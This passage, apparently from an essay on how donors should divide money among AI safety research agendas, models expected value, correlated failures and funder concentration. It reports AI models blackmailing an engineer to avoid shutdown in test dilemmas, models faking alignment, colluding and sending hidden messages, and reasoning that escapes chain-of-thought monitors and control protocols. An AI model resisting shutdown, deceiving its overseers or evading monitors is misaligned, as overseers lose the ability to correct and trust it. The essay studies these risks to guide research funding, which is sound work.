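Testing both agendas does 9.5 units of good on average in the first round. In the second, the giver has a 50% chance of doing 20 units with A and a 25% chance of doing 18 with B, which adds 14.5 on average. Testing A alone does 5 units on average in the first round. The giver then has a 50% chance of doing 30 with A and a 25% chance of doing 27 with B, which adds 21.75 on average.

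Testing A alone works better because the giver only needs to know about B if A fails. Smaller tests don't change the ranking. If the giver knew everything in advance, she would do 29 units of good on average. With tests of size t, she falls short of that by 5t if she tests both agendas and by 2.25t if she tests A first.

In this example, testing both at once is never the best plan, even under time pressure. Suppose the danger is close, so money spent in the second round does only a fraction f of the good it would have done earlier. Testing A first is still best if f is above about 0.69, but below that the giver should put everything into A immediately.

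Spreading can be best if B might close while the giver tests A. One commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets*, an online post about portfolio theory and giving, describes a charity that may go bust in any year when the giver doesn't support it. If B had more than a 41% chance of closing before the second round, testing both agendas would beat testing A first. This risk matters most when nobody else is funding B. The giver may also be able to keep B open for much less than the cost of a full test.

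In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about taking turns. Wu models a solver who can work on existing approaches to a problem or spend resources to think up another. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver becomes more doubtful of it as work on it fails, as the field did with agenda A. If she knows how hard the problem is, she should work on one approach up to a fixed limit, abandon it for good and start another. She should never work on two at once. Unlike in the example with 2.2 and 1.8 units, she has no reason to return to an old approach, because she can always find a fresh one that is as promising as the old ones were at first.

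The advice changes if she doesn't know how hard the problem is, since failure may then mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. In one of Wu's examples, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on easy problems. She works on one approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12. While the first approach fails, the probability that it is valid falls to about 41%. While the second fails, the probability that the first is valid rises to about 43%, because both failures suggest that the problem is hard. The first approach is still less likely to succeed quickly than it was before she tried the second, but the chance of quick success with a new approach has fallen further. So she works on the first two together until time 2.25. By then, she has split her effort for only about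 6% of the time.

AI safety resembles the harder version of Wu's problem, because people disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. A funder who dropped an agenda after a few disappointing years might therefore have reason to return to it if the alternatives also disappoint. Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who keeps only a share of the rewards of success sticks with each approach too long and tries too few new ones. A funder who wants research groups to alternate between approaches may therefore have to pay them to switch.

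All these plans depend on learning something before the danger arrives. Researchers can test an AI control protocol this year, but they may not be able to test the assumption that future systems will try to subvert their controls until such systems exist. Where no evidence will arrive in time, the field has to divide its money in advance, using its best estimates of how likely each agenda is to be sound.

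### How much of the field one giver supplies

A giver needs to split her gift only if it is large compared with the gap between the agendas. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, gives rough figures for thirteen funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
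| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

The total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, although some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving supplies about 54% of it, down from about 72% in 2025. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

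Some of these funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient Giving's main donors. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and he is among the funders of Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders.

By these figures, a gift of 10,000 dollars is one part in 185,000 of the year's total. To see how large a gift must be before splitting helps, suppose two equally promising agendas already have 300 million and 100 million dollars. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns to a research field are roughly logarithmic over a central range, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. On that assumption, a giver with less than 200 million dollars should give everything to the poorer agenda. A giver with 400 million should give 300 million to the poorer agenda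 and 100 million to the richer one, bringing both to 400 million. Only Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give more than 200 million dollars in 2026.

The gap between two small agendas can be much narrower, so a foundation with 20 million dollars may have reason to split between them. A single grant can also transform an agenda. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving approved 160 million dollars to start Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, and plans to give more than 70 million dollars over two years to Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control. The grant to Resolution is larger than the whole expected 2026 giving of ten of the thirteen funders.

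Coefficient Giving has to consider how bets are spread across the whole field, because its choices largely determine that spread. It reports that its AI teams work on different themes and hedge across possible arrival dates for transformative AI, and that a separate team plans for the possibility that the technology arrives within a few years.

The funder's main limit is staff time, which affects how widely it can spread its grants. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new member of its AI team would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Each new agenda takes up some of that person's time before any money moves. Spreading grants thinly may take more of a large funder's resources than the models above suggest, and someone who can judge a neglected agenda well may help more by becoming a grantmaker than by giving money.

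### The call for uncorrelated bets

Much more money may be coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that planned stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create 370 billion dollars in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away nearly 40 billion dollars a year across all causes. A twentieth of that yearly giving would more than double the AI safety funding on Manifund's list.

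Some people in effective altruism now argue that the field should respond by making uncorrelated bets. They say that as money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong things to missing good ideas that existing funders don't know how to evaluate.

The example with agendas that may be unsound supports part of this argument. Add a third agenda, C, which is independent of A and B and succeeds at the same rate if it is sound. Before any spending, C should get the first money only if it is more likely to be sound than A, which has a 50% chance. After the field has spent 4 units well on A and B without success, C should get the next money if it is more than 10% likely to be sound. After 10 such units, the threshold is 0.5%. A field with more money should therefore fund agendas that are less likely to be sound, even if its funders are risk-neutral.

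But this doesn't make independence valuable in itself. It gave no reason to fund B when both agendas were certain to work eventually. An unusual idea deserves money when its chance of success is higher than the leading agendas' remaining chances, and a funder still has to estimate both.

*Uncorrelated Bets* offers a different argument, based on compounding. Its example is a stock that each year has a 95% chance of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5% chance of wiping it out. The stock has an enormous expected return, but an investor who puts everything into it every year has only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after a century. A steadier mixture of investments would serve her better in the long run.

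A commenter on the post replied that this applies to investors because they reinvest their winnings, while the benefits of most gifts go to the people they help. The reply is right about most safety research, since a successful interpretability project doesn't multiply the money available for next year's grants. The compounding argument is stronger for gifts that bring in future donors, researchers or public trust. A scandal at one heavily funded organisation could reduce all of these at once, so a funder trying to build the field has some reason to avoid depending on a single group.

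### Finding out what others fund

In practice, most givers need to work out which agenda the field has neglected. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* gives similar advice about money that altruists invest before donating it.

Arb Research's review is a useful starting point because it covers the agendas' funders and staff numbers. It estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' outputs to match what people want, and 10 to 50 on unlearning. If returns were logarithmic and the two agendas equally important, one more researcher would do roughly 10 to 50 times as much good in unlearning as in the larger agenda. But an agenda may be small because experienced people think it is unlikely to work. The review isn't enough to rule that out, since its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

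Public records also take time to reflect new grants. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's grants database omits the 160 million dollars for Resolution and the 70 million for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving committed 352 million dollars to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. An agenda that looked neglected in July may have been well funded by September, so anyone planning a large gift should first ask the biggest funders what they intend to support.

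## Whether the agendas are separate bets

In the last section's model, agendas A and B were independent. But if both rest on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together, and dividing money between them gives little protection. A giver who diversifies to reduce her risk therefore has to ask what the agendas have in common.

### The portfolio argument

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows how advanced AI systems will be designed. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but it becomes more likely that at least one team's assumptions are right.

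Teams disagreed, for example, about how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Researchers can learn a lot from experiments on today's systems if future ones are similar, but theory matters more if they are not. Teams also disagreed about whether people should specify what they want directly or let a system learn it from data, and whether a single system is easier to make safe than one built from many separately trained parts that can check each other.

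On this view, an agenda is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. One suggestion was for grantmakers to filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery among those that pass.

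The argument doesn't determine how much promise a funder should give up to back an agenda that rests on a different assumption. Agendas with different methods also aren't necessarily separate bets, because two teams can disagree about almost everything and still depend on the same assumption.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such shared weaknesses by checking seven safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. They analysed the techniques and the literature but ran no experiments, and they describe the results as exploratory.

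They start from defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several protections so that a system stays safe when some fail. Suppose a system has ten protections that each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, harm occurs 10% of the time, so one protection would work as well as ten and the other nine are useless.

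Even a little correlation between failures removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten protections at once, and each protection still fails 10% of the time overall. The chance of harm is then about 1%, the same as with a single protection that fails 1% of the time, and a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent.

Dung and Mai chose these techniques:

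- **Human feedback** trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** uses a model to do the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined work.
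- **Representation engineering** finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

The table lists the techniques that each condition could defeat. It follows the paper's text, which differs from the paper's summary table in three places. The text describes deception and collusion as risks for iterated amplification, but the summary table marks that technique as safe from both. The text also describes extreme capabilities as a risk for Scientist AI, which the summary table marks as unclear.

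| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI | |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification | |
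| Models collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise dangerously from safety training | All except Scientist AI | |

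Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses, and the last two also share a sixth, collusion. All three are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, which is why they tend to fail together. A funder who divided money among them would not get much more protection than by funding one.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate is meant to expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on a human judge or on models refusing to collude. The only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation from training. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether developers can combine the two.

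They also recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest weaknesses. But their own text lists four weaknesses for iterated amplification, two for representation engineering, and two for Scientist AI, with a third unclear. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are also the only pair with no weakness in common.

Counting shared weaknesses is only a rough guide to how likely techniques are to fail together. The table counts a condition with a 1% probability the same as one with a 40% probability, and Dung and Mai don't estimate these probabilities. They also leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which can limit the harm from a badly aligned model. They think these approaches are promising additions because they work differently from the seven techniques in the table, so weaknesses may overlap less across the whole field than among those seven.

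### Layers of protection and research bets

The arithmetic of defence in depth applies to protections that operate together in one deployed system. A funder who divides money between agendas is often betting instead that at least one of them will produce a method that works. Arguments for diversification often conflate the two.

Safety techniques must be compatible to work as layers in the same system, but research bets don't have to be, because developers can use whichever one succeeds. According to Dung and Mai, the three feedback-based techniques and representation engineering combine easily with current training. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a new design. Representation engineering and Scientist AI, for example, could be a good pair of bets even if nobody could use them in the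 same system.

Layers don't have to be strong to be useful, either. A monitor that catches one in five of the failures that get past everything else cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. In the last section's field model, an agenda succeeds only if it could prevent a catastrophe alone, so the model undervalues this kind of work.

The value of a second agenda depends partly on whether developers can tell which method works. Suppose, as before, that A has a 50% chance of being sound and B independently has a 40% chance, and that both agendas produce a method that looks finished. If developers can test which method works, they have a 70% chance of having a safe one. If they can't, their best choice is A's method, which gives them a 50% chance, the same as if B had never been funded. If they can run both methods at once and either is enough, the chance is 70% even without a reliable test. Compatibility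 therefore matters most when developers can't trust their tests, which is a serious possibility if models can deceive the people testing them.

Dung and Mai also describe an intermediate case, in which developers keep a method in reserve. For example, if models began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that made this less likely. A reserve method is useful only if developers notice the problem while there is still time to switch.

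Layers all fail when one incident gets past them, whereas research bets can all fail because of a single fact about the world, which need not be technical. Scientist AI and iterated amplification work very differently, but neither will help if companies refuse to use safer systems that perform worse. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the safer systems instead, and that political work to make developers accept the drawbacks of those systems is crucial.

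### The weak point most techniques share

Six of the seven techniques depend on a model behaving well in situations its safety training did not cover. Research from 2026 shows that this is a weakness and that researchers can reduce it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The researchers think the main reason was that nearly all of the models' safety training was ordinary chat, while the tests required the model to use tools and act on its own. They think that without relevant training, the models relied on what they had learned earlier from large amounts of text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AI.

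To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant never took the unethical option lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of the model.

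This result matters for layered protection because training and testing are supposed to be separate layers, but they can fail together while both appear to work. If developers train on cases that resemble the test, the test stops detecting the failures that training left in place. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason.

A different kind of training carried over much better. Its examples showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The model did about as well on the test, and better in a broader assessment, after training on a set 28 times smaller than the large set of dilemmas. In another experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand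 why these methods work, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found another reason to expect techniques to fail together. They trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all start with a model already trained on a large body of text, so a problem at that earlier stage can affect all three.

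The evidence is more encouraging for failures that researchers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these problems all had public benchmarks, and a catastrophe might come from a failure that nobody can yet measure.

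Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, still wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey also describes a second shared weakness. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

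If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, every method that relies on reading their reasoning weakens at once, including chain-of-thought monitoring and the AI control protocols that use it. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to fund them even if they are less developed.

### How many bets the field is making

Arb Research sorted technical AI safety work from the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. They include methods for adjusting and monitoring a model's behaviour, interpretability, systems designed to be safe from the start, AI systems that supervise others, mathematical theory, interactions between many AI systems, and evaluations. Arb estimates that the field is growing about 20% a year.

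The 70 agendas are not 70 separate bets. Arb Research groups work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims or a shared circle of researchers, so different agendas may rest on the same assumptions. The compilers also split and merged agendas, so the total depends partly on their choices.

The difficulty each agenda is meant to handle is a better sign of overlap. In the optimistic case in Arb Research's review, models' written reasoning is accurate and their goals are short-term. In its worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people without practice and send each other hidden messages. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also considers scenarios ranging from easy to extremely difficult. Many of the agendas in Arb's review aim at the average case, including chain-of-thought monitoring, safeguards against misuse, weak-to-strong generalisation, data filtering and steering a model's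 internal activity. If alignment turns out to be much harder than average, they could all fall short.

Reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, aims at the worst case. The review estimates that 100 to 200 people work on it full time, but two leading teams have moved away from its most ambitious form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned to solving more immediate problems. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

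Each team may have made a good decision, but together they have made the field less varied. Lindsey explains the change partly by the urgent need to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models. That urgency is not evidence that full reverse engineering would fail. A giver who thinks full reverse engineering could still succeed now has more reason to support it, but she should first ask the people who left that work how much doubts about the approach influenced their decision.

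Arb Research's review doesn't cover security or resilience, which include some of the most independent bets. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society more resilient. The fourth area was added this year because a rise in incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

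Resilience work includes patching software vulnerabilities faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It can reduce harm whether or not the model involved is aligned, so it doesn't depend on how safety training generalises. It also covers models whose weights anyone can download, even if users remove the developers' safeguards. It probably offers less protection against a highly capable system that is trying to escape control.

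The Singapore Consensus also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. This could link protections that used to be separate. If the same model helps train, test and monitor a system, one flaw in that model could weaken all three.

### What a different agenda is worth

An extra agenda is valuable when it works and the agendas already funded don't. In this example, the numbers are invented and one success is enough. Agenda A has a 50% chance of working and agenda B a 45% chance, but both need safety training to generalise well. If it does, they succeed or fail independently, and if it doesn't, both fail. Agenda D doesn't need safety training to generalise well, and its success is independent of A's and B's.

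Suppose the shared assumption has a 60% chance of being true. A then works in five out of six cases where the assumption holds, and B in three out of four. The chance that B works and A fails is

0.6 × 1/6 × 3/4 = 7.5%.

The chance that D works and A fails is half of D's chance of working, because A fails half the time. D therefore adds more than B if D's chance of working is above 15%. A funder who already backs A should prefer D with a 20% chance of working to B with a 45% chance.

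The table shows how this threshold changes with the probability of the shared assumption. A's and B's overall chances stay at 50% and 45%, so the agendas are more closely correlated when the assumption is less likely.

| Chance the shared assumption is true | Chance that A or B works | Chance of working that D needs to match B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 75% | 65% | 30% |
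| 60% | 57.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the top row, A and B are independent, so D has to be as promising as B. In the bottom row, A always works if the assumption is true, so B never succeeds where A fails, and D is better than B if it has any chance of success. In general, if a and b are A's and B's chances of success and s is the probability that the shared assumption is true, D needs a chance of at least b × (1 − a/s) / (1 − a) to match B.

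This supports Dung and Mai's advice that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest. But an agenda isn't worth funding just because it is different. D is still a worse bet than B when the shared assumption has a 60% chance of being true and D has a 10% chance of success. Few funders could confidently tell whether an agenda has a 10% or a 20% chance of success, especially an unfamiliar one.

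An agenda can be worth even more if it works mainly when the others fail. Suppose agenda E also has a 20% chance of working overall, but works only when safety training fails to generalise. It then adds 20 percentage points to A's chance, twice as much as D does. Real agendas are unlikely to fit this pattern so exactly, but research designed for badly aligned models, such as AI control, should be judged by how well it would work on those models.

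Funders can also try to make the shared assumption more likely to hold. In the 60% example, a funder who already backs A and B would add 8.5 percentage points by also funding D at a 20% chance. Research that raised the chance of good generalisation from 60% to 70% would add 9.6 points, because it would help both A and B. Work like that of Kutasov and colleagues may therefore be as valuable as an unrelated bet. Which is better depends on how much a given sum can improve generalisation, which nobody has reliably estimated.

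Correlation matters just as much to a giver who diversifies to be surer of making a difference herself. If A and B were independent, backing both would cut her chance of funding nothing that works from 50% to 27.5%. If both instead depend on one assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, backing both cuts that chance only to 42.5%. Backing A and the less promising D would cut it to 40%.
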